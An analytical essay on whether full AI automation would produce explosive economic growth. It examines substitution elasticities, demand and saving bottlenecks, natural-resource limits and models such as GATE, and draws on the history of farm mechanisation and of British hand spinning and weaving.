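Even if machines did all the work, official statistics might not show explosive growth. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example in which this average stays low under full automation.

At first people consume a single good, and its output grows by 2 per cent a year. Then machines take over production entirely and a new good appears. For the next 14 years, productivity in making both goods grows by 30 per cent a year. People already have as much of the old good as they want at its current price, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one. By the end, the old good accounts for 1/67 of their spending.

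After that, output of the old good doubles every year, while productivity in making the new one stops rising. Each doubling halves the old good's relative price, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP therefore grows by 100 per cent divided by 67, or 1.5 per cent a year. Had nobody invented the new good, GDP would have doubled every year, although people would have been much worse off.

The Baumol effect also moves spending towards slow-growing activities, but economists usually apply it to existing goods that still need human work. In Trammell's example, people switch to something that didn't exist before automation. The podcast makes the same point with an imaginary economy that produces only horses. More horses make people better off up to a point, but it might be that no number of horses is as good as what a middle-class American consumes today.

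The example is weak as an argument against explosive growth, because GDP rises 67-fold in 14 years, easily meeting Besiroglu's ten-year test, before measured growth drops to 1.5 per cent. Trammell says the example can be extended with more and more goods, so that every good eventually grows fast but GDP never does. This requires people to keep moving their spending to whatever is improving slowly at the time. Jess Riedel, commenting on the post, argues that the result comes almost entirely from the assumed preferences and has little to do with automation, so past growth is still a reasonable guide. Trammell himself doesn't consider the example a very strong reason to expect slow growth, and thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably push growth above 10 per cent a year eventually.

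### Buyers and savers

Automation might also reduce demand for what it produces. In *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper published in October, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output. Consumers would then buy a smaller share, which could leave AI innovators with too little return.

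The BIS, which serves the world's central banks, described the mechanism in more detail in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*. Automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, into further investment in AI. Firms that look ahead see a shrinking market for consumer goods and decide that automating the next task would be unprofitable. In simulations, growth rises, then falls below its historical trend as automation stalls. The same model produces explosive growth when innovation depends less on consumer demand.

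Martin Ford's older argument was that people without wages can't buy things. In the BIS version, total spending can be sustained for a long time because firms buy machines from one another. But consumer spending can grow even as its share of output falls. If investment rises from 20 to 60 per cent of output while output grows tenfold, consumption still grows fivefold. Firms that invent better machines can also sell them to other firms. The bottleneck therefore arises only if innovation depends closely on consumer spending, and the BIS acknowledges that nobody yet knows how closely it does.

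Weak demand doesn't have to slow automation, either. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm ignores the sales its own layoffs take from its rivals, so firms automate more than is good even for their own profits. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*, find that AI can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, but that central banks can turn the slump into a boom by stimulating demand, though inflation poses some difficulty. Alex Imas tried to model a shrinking economy in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* and concluded that it takes unrealistically extreme assumptions. Under milder assumptions, growth could still move towards the lower end of current forecasts.

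Edhan and Hellman worry about too little saving rather than too little spending. Workers' savings help finance automation, but automation reduces workers' income. Edhan and Hellman therefore ask when the owners of machines will save enough to finance further automation without workers' savings, a point they call "breakaway".

Suppose that continued automation requires investment of 20 per cent of national income, that workers save 5 per cent of what they earn, and that owners save 30 per cent. When workers receive 60 per cent of income, total saving is 15 per cent, so automation has to slow down. When workers receive 30 per cent, owners alone save 21 per cent of national income, which is enough to finance continued automation. In this example, moving income from workers to owners helps to finance automation. Edhan and Hellman find that this shift can help even when the latest step in automation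 lowers output.

The two problems are unlikely to occur together, because an economy that runs short of consumers by investing so much has plenty of savings. Trammell and Korinek also consider whether people might respond to explosive growth by saving less. With the preferences economists usually assume, the saving rate can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, because the return on saving rises so steeply.

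### Land, energy and raw materials

Machines can build more machines, but they can't make more land or sunlight. If output can't grow without more of such an input, the shortage eventually stops growth and the input's owners receive nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon, since owners of natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income today and the share isn't clearly rising.

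They therefore use a milder model, in which land always receives 5 per cent of income and capital receives the rest after full automation. Long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy can't accumulate. Labour and land now receive about two thirds of income, so technological progress of 1.3 per cent a year gives growth of about 2 per cent. After full automation, land is the only such input, and the same progress gives growth of 26 per cent. If land's share were 20 per cent, growth would be 6.5 per cent.

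Growth would approach the 26 per cent rate very gradually. With an initial capital-output ratio of 3 and a saving rate of 20 per cent, growth in the model takes more than a century to reach even 15 per cent, unless technological progress speeds up or machines become much cheaper relative to what they produce.

Physical limits leave a lot of room for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and Trammell and Korinek put the figure above 5,000. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Rare-earth metals occur throughout the Earth's crust in low concentrations, so extracting more of them depends mostly on energy.

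If output grew by 30 per cent a year and land use grew in proportion, cities and factories would cover all habitable land in 16 years. If people allowed building on only a tenth of it, they would reach the limit in seven. Firms would use land and energy more efficiently as prices rose, so this would take longer, but the calculation suggests that natural limits would stop an explosion only after it had begun. The speed of construction is a more immediate constraint. The BIS reports that the AI industry is already short of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment.

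### Work that can stay human

People may also want some things only from other people. Korinek expects continued demand for human work in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI, according to his paper with Trammell. If so, machines might never do every job, even if they could. That would prevent explosive growth only if the rest of the economy couldn't expand without this work.

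Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which adds to output without limiting it. Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps expanding. The economy then automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Growth depends on how fast computing power expands, much as it depends on machines in the capital-only model. Human wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and the labour share falls towards zero.

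Whether a service is bottleneck or supplementary work depends on how readily people accept substitutes for it. Suppose people spend 10 per cent of their income on services that only humans can provide. The supply of these services never grows, while the supply of everything else grows by 30 per cent a year. The parameter σ measures how easily other goods can replace the human services.

| Years | σ = 0.5: human services' share of spending | σ = 0.5: growth | σ = 2: human services' share of spending | σ = 2: growth |
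|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% | 10% | 27% |
| 10 | 61% | 12% | 3% | 29% |
| 20 | 95% | 1% | 1% | 30% |

When σ is 0.5, human services are a bottleneck and output can never rise more than tenfold, but it still grows about sixfold in the first ten years, an average of almost 20 per cent a year. When σ is 2, human services are supplementary, and people can keep providing them forever while growth stays close to 30 per cent a year.

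Trammell and Korinek note that people still spend money on horses and sailing boats, even though cars and motorboats have replaced them for most purposes. That spending is a small part of a much larger economy, and supplementary work would be in a loosely similar position. Live music could easily follow the same pattern, but childcare might take a growing share of spending if parents refused any substitute.

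Human oversight of AI is more likely to become a bottleneck, because other production would depend on it. If a person had to approve every new drug, building plan and loan, the number of people qualified to check them would limit the output of all three. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such requirements as equivalent to leaving those tasks unautomated. They concede that explosive growth might well not happen if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks for this reason and σ were about a third, though they consider both numbers pessimistic.

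## How well automated work can make up for the rest

Erdil and Besiroglu call a σ of about a third pessimistic, but nobody can check this directly. The dispute is about how well the tasks that AI takes over can make up for the tasks that people keep, in an economy with perhaps a thousand times as much AI work as today. No such economy has existed, and statistical agencies don't record the price or quantity of individual tasks such as reading a scan or calming a patient. Economists therefore use estimates of how easily other things, mostly machines and workers, replace each other.

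### Machines and workers

The usual method compares prices with quantities. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of using machines, firms increase the amount of machinery per worker by σ per cent, as long as nothing else changes. But technology changes too, and it can favour workers or machines. With both effects,

growth of K/L = σ · growth of W/R + (1−σ) · (growth of A_L − growth of A_K)

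K/L is machinery per worker, W/R is the wage relative to the rental cost of machines, and A_L and A_K are the productivity of labour and of capital. (Here σ is the elasticity between capital and labour, not between tasks.)

*Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (Young, 2025) reports that in American private industry from 1987 to 2021, machinery per worker grew by 1.7 per cent a year and the relative wage by 0.9 per cent. If technology favoured neither capital nor labour, σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, would be 1.9. If labour's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's, σ would be 0.5. The two explanations fit the figures equally well, and Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed in 1978 that such data alone cannot distinguish them.

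Every estimate therefore needs an extra assumption. Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of labour, capital and materials are unrelated to one another. With yearly data on 61 industries, this assumption gives an elasticity of around one half, which Jones and Tonetti quote as 0.4 to 0.5. Young calls the assumption heroic, and Young's checks can't confirm it because they take the estimated elasticity as given.

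Reviews of the literature mostly agree with Young. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, and three quarters of them were below one. From their review, Young takes a value of about 0.5, corrected for journals' preference for certain results. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from the same review, which is also adjusted for the studies' methods. For the United States alone, Knoblach and colleagues consider 0.45 to 0.87 plausible.

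These estimates may not apply to AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that one widely used estimate, 0.5 to 0.7, is for traditional capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that an economy-wide elasticity can differ a good deal from the one firms face when choosing between AI and workers.

Separating the types of capital changes the result. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* uses European data to distinguish computers, communications equipment and intellectual property from traditional capital. It finds that the elasticity of substitution between labour and the first group is above one, while traditional capital complements labour. AI seems closer to software than to traditional capital such as warehouses, so this is the best statistical evidence against a low σ.

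### From machines to tasks

Jones and Tonetti don't address Jerbashian's paper, but their reasoning offers a reply to it. When wages rise, firms use machines more intensively in tasks already automated, and they also automate some tasks that people do. The elasticity between capital and labour captures both responses. The elasticity between tasks must be lower, because it describes only how the mix changes while the list of automated tasks stays the same. On this reasoning, software could replace workers easily by taking over their tasks, even if the tasks were poor substitutes for one another.

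This and computers' falling share of income are their main reasons for choosing 0.3. The argument puts an upper limit on σ but doesn't show how far below that limit σ is. If firms automate few tasks in response to a single year's change in wages, estimates from yearly data, such as Young's, could be close to σ.

Jones and Tonetti also recalculated their history of American private business since 1950 with other values:

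| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement at a task, minus people's (at least) | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Yearly productivity growth from people and other sources (at most) | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| Share of productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% |

The last column is hard to believe because it implies that everything affecting productivity, apart from machines, got worse by almost 1 per cent a year for seven decades. That favours a lower σ, but only if the AI-generated measure of automation is right. If tasks moved to machines half as fast as estimated, then at σ = 0.3, people and other sources could have contributed as much as 1.1 per cent a year, and machines would hardly have needed to improve faster than people.

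Whether growth eventually explodes in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation depends on σ. An explosion requires Φ to exceed 1. If automation starts at its historical pace, their approximate formula puts Φ at 0.8 when σ is 0.1, just under 1 when σ is 0.3, and 1.3 when σ is 0.5. Φ reaches 1 when σ is about 0.32, and no existing method can estimate σ precisely enough to distinguish 0.32 from 0.3.

### Are bottleneck arguments relying on an unusually low σ?

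Erdil and Besiroglu argue that σ would have to be below about a third to block massive increases in output, which they describe as "perhaps below the standard range". They take that range, 0.45 to 0.87, from Knoblach and colleagues. Young's estimate is near the bottom of the range but still above a third, which supports their argument, though the 0.3 from Gechert and colleagues' review does not. More importantly, all these estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, whereas σ measures substitution between tasks. If Jones and Tonetti are right that such estimates are upper limits on σ, a capital–labour elasticity of 0.5 is compatible with a σ of 0.3 or 0.2.

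A low σ may matter less than either side suggests, however, if workers can change tasks. Take Erdil and Besiroglu's example, in which a tenth of tasks stay with people and the rest become free:

| σ | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.33 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 0 | No change | 10 times |

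Even at a σ of zero, output rises tenfold if the displaced workers move. A low σ therefore prevents a large increase only if displaced workers don't move or people keep a much larger share of the tasks. The table exaggerates what AI could add to today's economy, because machines already do many tasks, but the contrast between its columns would remain.

### The pandemic as an experiment

Matthew Barnett estimates a far higher elasticity in an article for Epoch AI on automating remote work. He used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classified 34 per cent of them as tasks people could do remotely. He then treated remote and on-site work as the two inputs to the economy and fitted a production function to American data since 2008.

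Most of the useful variation came from 2020, when about a third of workers began working from home. GDP fell by 9.2 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. Part of the drop came from millions of people leaving the workforce. The best fit was an elasticity of 12.9, which Barnett says to take with "a huge grain of salt".

As a check, Barnett uses a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers, which suggests a value of around 4 after correcting for publication bias. Barnett's pessimistic case uses 0.5, a common assumption for how well other goods replace food. The next table uses the same production function, with remote work at 34 per cent of the total and on-site work unchanged.

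| σ | 10 times as much remote work | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Output × 1.2 | × 1.2 | × 1.2 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| 1 | × 2.2 | × 4.8 | × 10 |
| 4 | × 3.5 | × 26 | × 241 |
| 10 | × 3.8 | × 31 | × 303 |

Whether the elasticity σ is above or below one affects output far more than whether it is 4 or 10. At σ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in automated work would multiply output by 1.5 if no displaced workers moved to on-site jobs, and by 2.3 if all of them did. In Barnett's pessimistic scenario, half of them move and output roughly doubles. Barnett considers the high elasticity more likely and thinks GDP would probably rise tenfold.

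Critics of the estimate object that the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move. Their success is weak evidence that online work can replace cleaning, surgery or firefighting. Large government payments also supported spending, so GDP fell less than it would have without them. Both problems make the estimated elasticity too high.

Another problem with the pandemic evidence is that moving a task to the home doesn't replace it with a different task. An accountant who starts working from home still does the same accounts. Barnett accepts that many tasks may have been suitable for remote work all along, but argues that this leads to the same conclusion, because AI could then automate more of the economy.

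The gain would be large, but far smaller than a 300-fold rise. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46 per cent of American wages. If AI did that share of all work in unlimited quantities and σ were 0.5, output would rise to 1.9 times its starting level if displaced workers stayed idle, and to 3.4 times if they all moved to other work. Over 15 years, that is growth of 4 to 9 per cent a year, compared with 46 per cent a year for a 300-fold rise.

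The check against skilled and unskilled workers has a similar weakness, because the two groups can do some of the same tasks. A graduate can wait tables, and an experienced clerk without a degree can often do a graduate's job. An elasticity of 4 between the groups therefore partly measures substitution within tasks. 0.5 is not a safe lower limit either, because economists who study the materials that American industries buy from one another have found elasticities close to zero.

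### When the easy substitutions run out

Even a perfect estimate of σ from 2020 would reflect only a modest change in the amount of remote work. The production function holds σ constant however far the economy moves from its starting point, and critics regard this assumption as the least reliable part of Barnett's calculation.

Suppose a health service can treat patients in two ways, and patients like both equally well. A video clinic needs three hours of desk work and one hour of on-site work per patient, and an ordinary clinic needs one hour of desk work and three on site. With 34 hours of desk work and 66 hours on site, the service can treat 25 patients. Every four extra hours of desk work let it treat one more patient by moving others to video clinics, so desk work seems to be a perfect substitute for on-site work.

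This lasts until desk work has grown almost sixfold. By then every patient uses a video clinic and the service treats 66 patients. More desk work can't raise that number, because each patient still needs an hour on site. Someone who extrapolated from the elasticity measured during the early expansion would expect a thousandfold increase in desk work to allow about 8,500 patients, but the service would still treat 66.

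Real economies have thousands of products and methods, so the change would be more gradual, but there are signs that elasticities shift over time. In a study of nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, Jerbashian finds an elasticity above one that rose until 2008 and then fell. Researchers who let the elasticity between capital and labour vary in American data have found that it was 0.8 to 0.9 until the 1980s and then began a long decline.

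Substitution can also become easier over long periods. A restaurant with a kitchen designed for six cooks can't do much with cheap machines this year. When it next refits the kitchen, it can choose equipment that needs two cooks, and by then somebody may have invented a machine that needs none. Estimates of substitutability that allow decades for adjustment should therefore be higher than those based on yearly changes.

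Economists can describe this as a higher long-run σ or, like Jones and Tonetti, as automation of further tasks with σ unchanged. Either is reasonable, but a forecast that combines a high long-run σ with rapid automation counts some of the same changes twice.

### A single fixed value in GATE

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic effects of AI automation, may have this problem. It combines tasks with essentially the same production function as Jones and Tonetti and keeps σ fixed throughout a simulation. Users can set σ from about 0.17 to 0.83. The default, about 0.61, comes from the middle of Knoblach and colleagues' range, which the paper describes as long-run elasticities between capital and labour. The model then simulates task automation in addition to using this elasticity.

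GATE also applies the capital–labour estimates, oddly, to substitution between tasks, but assumes an elasticity of exactly one when it combines all that work with buildings and equipment. A shortage of buildings and equipment therefore never caps output, whereas it would if the model used Young's 0.5 there.

With the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and it passes 30 per cent a year when AI can do between 50 and 70 per cent of them. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, conclude that Baumol effects are weaker than they had expected, since even much lower values of σ usually do not prevent a large acceleration. They then added obstacles to the model, including investors' uncertainty and displaced workers who never move to other work. With all the obstacles included, growth still reaches 12 per cent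 a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

The weak effect of σ is probably due largely to how fast GATE automates tasks. Under the model's production function, automating 30 per cent of tasks, with unlimited AI work on them, raises output by about 80 per cent at the default σ and 39 per cent at a σ of 0.3, before any growth in other capital. Spread over 15 years, those gains would add 4 and 2.2 percentage points, respectively, to annual growth. Growth above 20 per cent a year requires the same gains within a few years, and they come that quickly in GATE because the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone.

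Potlogea and Ho concede that the default forecasts are "far too aggressive to be plausible" and call the model's figure of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still think the model's broad conclusions are informative. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that a single constant parameter is too simple, because the ways AI and human work complement or replace each other are probably much more complex and will change over time.

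*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also sets σ at 0.61, for tasks within AI research, but the value hardly affects its main result. Progress in the range of research tasks AI can do has an estimated return of 3.45, and the return would still be about 1.3 if σ were zero. An explosion requires a return above one. The doubtful condition is how quickly AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, and that doesn't depend on σ.

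### Data that would narrow the range

Firms' own accounts could replace some of the borrowed numbers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) uses data on individual firms' spending to study whether businesses are substituting AI for labour. Stevens works at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software and so has direct data on many of these payments.

Data on spending alone isn't enough to determine σ. A firm might spend more on AI because the price fell and it bought enough extra AI to outweigh the lower price, which would mean σ is above one, or because AI took over additional tasks, which can happen at any σ. To tell these apart, researchers would need to record which tasks AI does at each firm, what it costs, and how much human work the firm buys for the remaining tasks.

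They could then follow firms where the list of automated tasks stays the same while the price of AI drops. If the price fell by 90 per cent relative to wages, spending on AI relative to human work would fall to a fifth of its previous level at σ = 0.3, to about a third at 0.5 and to 63 per cent at 0.8. At σ = 1.5 it would more than triple. A few years of such records could show whether σ is above or below one, although separating 0.3 from 0.5 would take more precise data.

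Researchers would have to study work where AI is already almost free to learn whether σ falls as the easy substitutions run out. Translation is a possible case, because software drafts translations for almost nothing while people still check contracts and medical documents. If another tenfold fall in the cost of drafts no longer increased the amount of finished translation, checking would have become the bottleneck.

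## What happened to farm and craft employment

Translation is a small occupation, but farming and textile work once employed a large part of the population. Machines made both so productive that most of their workers were eventually no longer needed. In some places, historians can follow over more than a century whether these workers moved to other tasks or stayed idle.

### Farm workers since 1800

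In *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960*, Lebergott (1966) built a US series that counts workers aged ten and over, including enslaved people.

| Year | Farm workers (millions) | Share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 1.4 | 74% |
| 1840 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 1880 | 8.9 | 51% |
| 1900 | 11.7 | 40% |
| 1910 | 11.8 | 31% |
| 1930 | 10.6 | 22% |
| 1950 | 7.9 | 12% |
| 1960 | 6.0 | 8% |

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, put farming's share of employment at about 3 per cent in 1970 and below 2 per cent today. They count only people aged 18 to 64, and other series also differ by a few points. *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, an essay on farm mechanisation, gives 20 per cent for 1930 and 6 per cent for 1960.

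The earliest figures are rough. An economic historian who revised the series in the 1960s assumed that far fewer boys worked in 1800, which raised the farm share for that year to 82 per cent. *Revised Estimates of the United States Workforce, 1800-1860* (Weiss, 1986) brought it back down to 77 per cent. By 1860 the estimates agree to within half a percentage point. On Weiss's figures, nearly two in five farm workers that year were enslaved people, who were not free to look for other work.

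The share of workers on farms fell for decades while the number of farm workers was still growing. Between 1880 and 1910 the American labour force grew by about 20 million people and the farm workforce by only 3 million, so farming's share of employment fell by 20 percentage points. The number of farm workers began to fall only after 1910.

Trade also affects any one country's figures. Between 1860 and 1880, farm employment grew by about half in the United States and shrank by about a sixth in the United Kingdom, as large amounts of American wheat entered European markets. Some British farm jobs disappeared because of competition from Midwestern farms rather than mechanization in Britain.

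Countries that developed later shifted out of farming much faster. In South Korea, the share of workers in agriculture fell from 65 per cent in 1960 to 5 per cent in 2018, according to *The economics of malnutrition* (2022). The same change took the United States well over a century.

### The order in which machines took over farm tasks

Early American farmers threshed grain with flails or horses. From the 1860s, steam engines raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, Deming and colleagues report, though it took another half-century for farmers everywhere to adopt them. Ploughing was much harder to mechanise. Inventors had steam ploughs by the 1830s, but even decades later the machines could weigh over 30,000 pounds, broke down easily and were too expensive for small farms. A farmer who bought one still needed horses to pull other equipment.

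Henry Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first tractor to sell in large numbers. It was light, cost under $1,000 and ran on an internal combustion engine. It could plough and pull a grain harvester, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn without destroying the crop. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 estimate that such tractors could do 77 per cent of the field operations in growing grain but only 38 per cent in row crops such as corn.

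That 38 per cent was worth very little to a corn farmer. Five or six horses could run the whole farm, and the operations a tractor couldn't do still required four to six, so a tractor would have replaced hardly any horses. In 1922 only about 6 per cent of Corn Belt farms had a tractor.

International Harvester solved the problem in the mid-1920s with the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and adjustable wheels. Gross finds that tractors spread first through the wheat counties of the Dakotas and Kansas in the 1920s, then through the corn counties of Iowa, Illinois and Nebraska in the 1930s. *The Yeoman's Portfolio* (2026) infers farmers' attitudes to risk from the crops they chose, and finds that these attitudes also help to predict how fast tractors spread in the 1920s.

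How long the tractor took depends on what one counts. These figures come from Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 97% |

Large farms bought tractors first, so machines supplied most farm power while three quarters of farms still had no tractor. Many farms also used tractors alongside draft animals for years. In 1940, four fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules.

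Farmers mechanized harvesting later. After the Second World War, they bought combines, corn pickers, cotton pickers and hay balers, most of which worked best with a tractor. If farmers had used as much labour per acre in 1959 as in 1944, the main field crops would have taken 3.7 billion more hours of work, more than half of them for harvesting.

Picking soft fruit still takes a lot of human work, because a picker has to judge ripeness and handle the fruit gently. American fruit pickers have not become scarce or well paid, although the simplest task models predict both for people who do the last unautomated tasks. Many are poor seasonal migrants, and about half of hired crop workers lack legal permission to work in the country. A task can limit production and still pay badly if enough people can do it and have few better options.

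### Why cheaper food did not keep people on farms

Between 1930 and 1960, output per hour of American farm labour rose fourfold, so farms would have had to sell four times as much to need the same hours of work. The country's labour force grew by only about half, so farm sales per American worker would have had to rise about 2.6-fold. People who already had enough to eat had no use for that much more food. As they got richer, they bought more meat and a wider variety of food, but spent most of the extra income on other things.

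Tractors also added to the food supply by replacing horses and mules, which freed the land used to grow their feed. Around 1915, horses and mules on farms and in cities consumed the crops from 93 million acres, more than a fifth of harvested cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million acres. Olmstead and Rhode think the freed land almost surely lowered crop and livestock prices and contributed to the farm crisis between the world wars.

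Before 1910, farm productivity was rising, but demand grew faster, so the number of farmers increased. Immigration and high birth rates increased the number of people to feed, railways opened new land, and foreign customers bought American grain.

### How much of the move machines explain

Olmstead and Rhode estimate how much labour the tractor saved by comparing the hours that farms needed with tractors and with horses. By 1960, tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours a year, or the work of 1.7 million full-time workers. That equals 27 per cent of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Their more generous assumptions about the post-war years would raise the share to about 35 per cent. In 1944, tractors saved farmers 940 million hours of field work and another 760 million hours of looking after animals.

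Caunedo and Keller (2023), in *Capital Embodied Structural Change*, study how improvements in all equipment, not just tractors, affected the movement of workers between sectors. They infer these improvements from falls in the quality-adjusted price of equipment relative to consumer goods. They put these prices into a model of farming, manufacturing and services in the United States from 1948 to 2020. Then they remove the differences between sectors in all other productivity growth, so that only differences in machinery can move workers from one sector to another.

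In that simulation, farming's share of employment falls by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points in Caunedo and Keller's data. Better machines therefore explain the whole move out of farming. They had this effect even though farm equipment improved more slowly than equipment in factories and offices, because farms already relied heavily on machines in 1948 and, by Caunedo and Keller's estimates, machines replaced workers more easily there. Their elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.23 in farming, 0.84 in manufacturing and 0.74 in services.

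The result depends on that flexibility. If capital's share of income in each sector follows its historical path instead of responding to cheaper machines, better equipment explains about 60 per cent of the move. A June 2023 version, which used a simpler production function and data ending in 2016, gave 88 per cent. Caunedo and Keller call their results preliminary. Their data begin in 1948, after most of the fall in the farm share.

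The model also assumes that people buy hardly any more food when its relative price falls. The elasticity of substitution between the three sectors is 0.01, so halving that price raises food purchases relative to other purchases by less than 1 per cent. The real response is probably somewhat larger. The model does not account for richer households tending to spend a smaller share of their income on food, and the very low elasticity partly makes up for this.

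Alvarez-Cuadrado, Long and Poschke also find that the ease of replacing farm workers with capital was an important reason Americans moved out of farming. But Herrendorf, Herrington and Valentinyi, in *Sectoral Technology and Structural Transformation*, attribute most of the post-war movement between sectors to technical progress that works as if each worker had become more productive. It is hard to tell from prices and quantities alone whether machines or labour improved, which is also a problem for estimates of σ.

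Tractors displaced some farm workers, but they also replaced workers who had already left for other jobs. Caunedo, Felix and Manysheva, in *The Origins of Structural Transformation*, study places in Brazil where large non-farm employers arrived between 1986 and 2017. Local wages rose, people left agriculture, and the remaining farms merged and mechanised. American farmers had a similar motive to mechanise, since a tractor let them get the work done on time without finding hired hands.

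### Hand spinning

Before the Industrial Revolution, women and children in homes across Britain spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn by hand. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population, probably more than any other work outside agriculture. An earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimates that it employed up to a fifth of all women and children.

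Inventors mechanised the spinning of cotton first, and of wool and flax later. Water wheels and then steam engines drove the machines, and output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Spinners and their families smashed some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 pamphlet proposed taxing them.

Demand for yarn grew enormously, but by far less than a hundredfold. By 1851 the new spinning factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population. If each factory worker made a hundred times as much as a hand spinner, Britain was producing very roughly ten times as much yarn per person as in 1770, with only a small fraction of the old workforce. More than half of the factory workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have had to find other kinds of work.

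Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider relies on what people wrote at the time. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young found work for women almost everywhere, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834, a government commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's employment. Of the 1,563 that replied, 14 per cent had no work for women and 34 per cent had little or only irregular work. Some parishes blamed the loss of spinning, though the commission had not asked about it.

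Schneider also finds that, among places that appear in both sources, more than 40 per cent had spinning around 1770 and none did by 1834, when half reported little or irregular work for women. Many women had spun in the months when farms didn't need them, so they often lost part of their yearly income rather than a whole job. How badly a family suffered depended on who was in it and what other work was available in the district. The harm began in the 1780s and lasted until at least the mid-1830s, longer than most working lives.

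Many economists and historians, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, doubt that technology has ever caused lasting mass unemployment. The parish replies describe a shortage of work, which counts against some scholars' argument that women left paid work in this period because they preferred housework or leisure. The replies are weaker evidence about what caused the shortage, because the population was growing fast and a parish could run short of work for other reasons. They also don't show how many former spinners found other work. Schneider makes a strong case that machines left many women short of work for decades, but nobody can reliably estimate how many.

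Humphries and Schneider explain in *Stranded spinsters* that spinning received little attention, despite being such a large occupation, because nearly all the workers were women and children using simple equipment at home. They came across the subject through a separate dispute over whether spinners' wages were high enough to make inventing the machines worthwhile.

### Weaving by hand and in factories

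Spinning machines ruined hand spinners but at first made weavers better off. Allen (2017), in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, describes how factory spinning spread in the 1780s and made yarn cheap and plentiful. People still wove cloth by hand, so demand for weavers soared, and Allen finds that their earnings rose. This "golden age" ended as mills installed power looms, which made cloth even cheaper and left many hand weavers poor and out of work.

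Machine-made yarn lowered the price of cloth without changing how much a weaver could make in an hour, so weavers had more work when customers bought more cloth. Power looms also lowered the price, but they let one person make far more cloth, so the same sales required far fewer weavers.

Suppose a piece of cloth costs 100 pence, of which 60 pays for yarn and 40 for weaving. Machines first cut the cost of yarn by 90%. Later, power looms let each weaver make ten times as much cloth for the same pay, which cuts the cost of weaving by 90% too. The table shows the number of weavers as a multiple of the original number, for two values of the price elasticity of demand, ε.

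| Stage | Price of cloth | Weavers if ε = 0.5 | Weavers if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work by hand | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine-made yarn | 46 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Power looms as well | 10 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Cheap yarn creates jobs for weavers whether the price elasticity of demand for cloth (ε) is 0.5 or 1.5. Once weaving is mechanized too, the number of jobs depends on ε. At 0.5, two thirds of the original jobs disappear. At 1.5, there are still three times as many weavers as at the start, but they work at power looms in mills, and a hand weaver who can't get one of those jobs doesn't benefit from the industry's growth.

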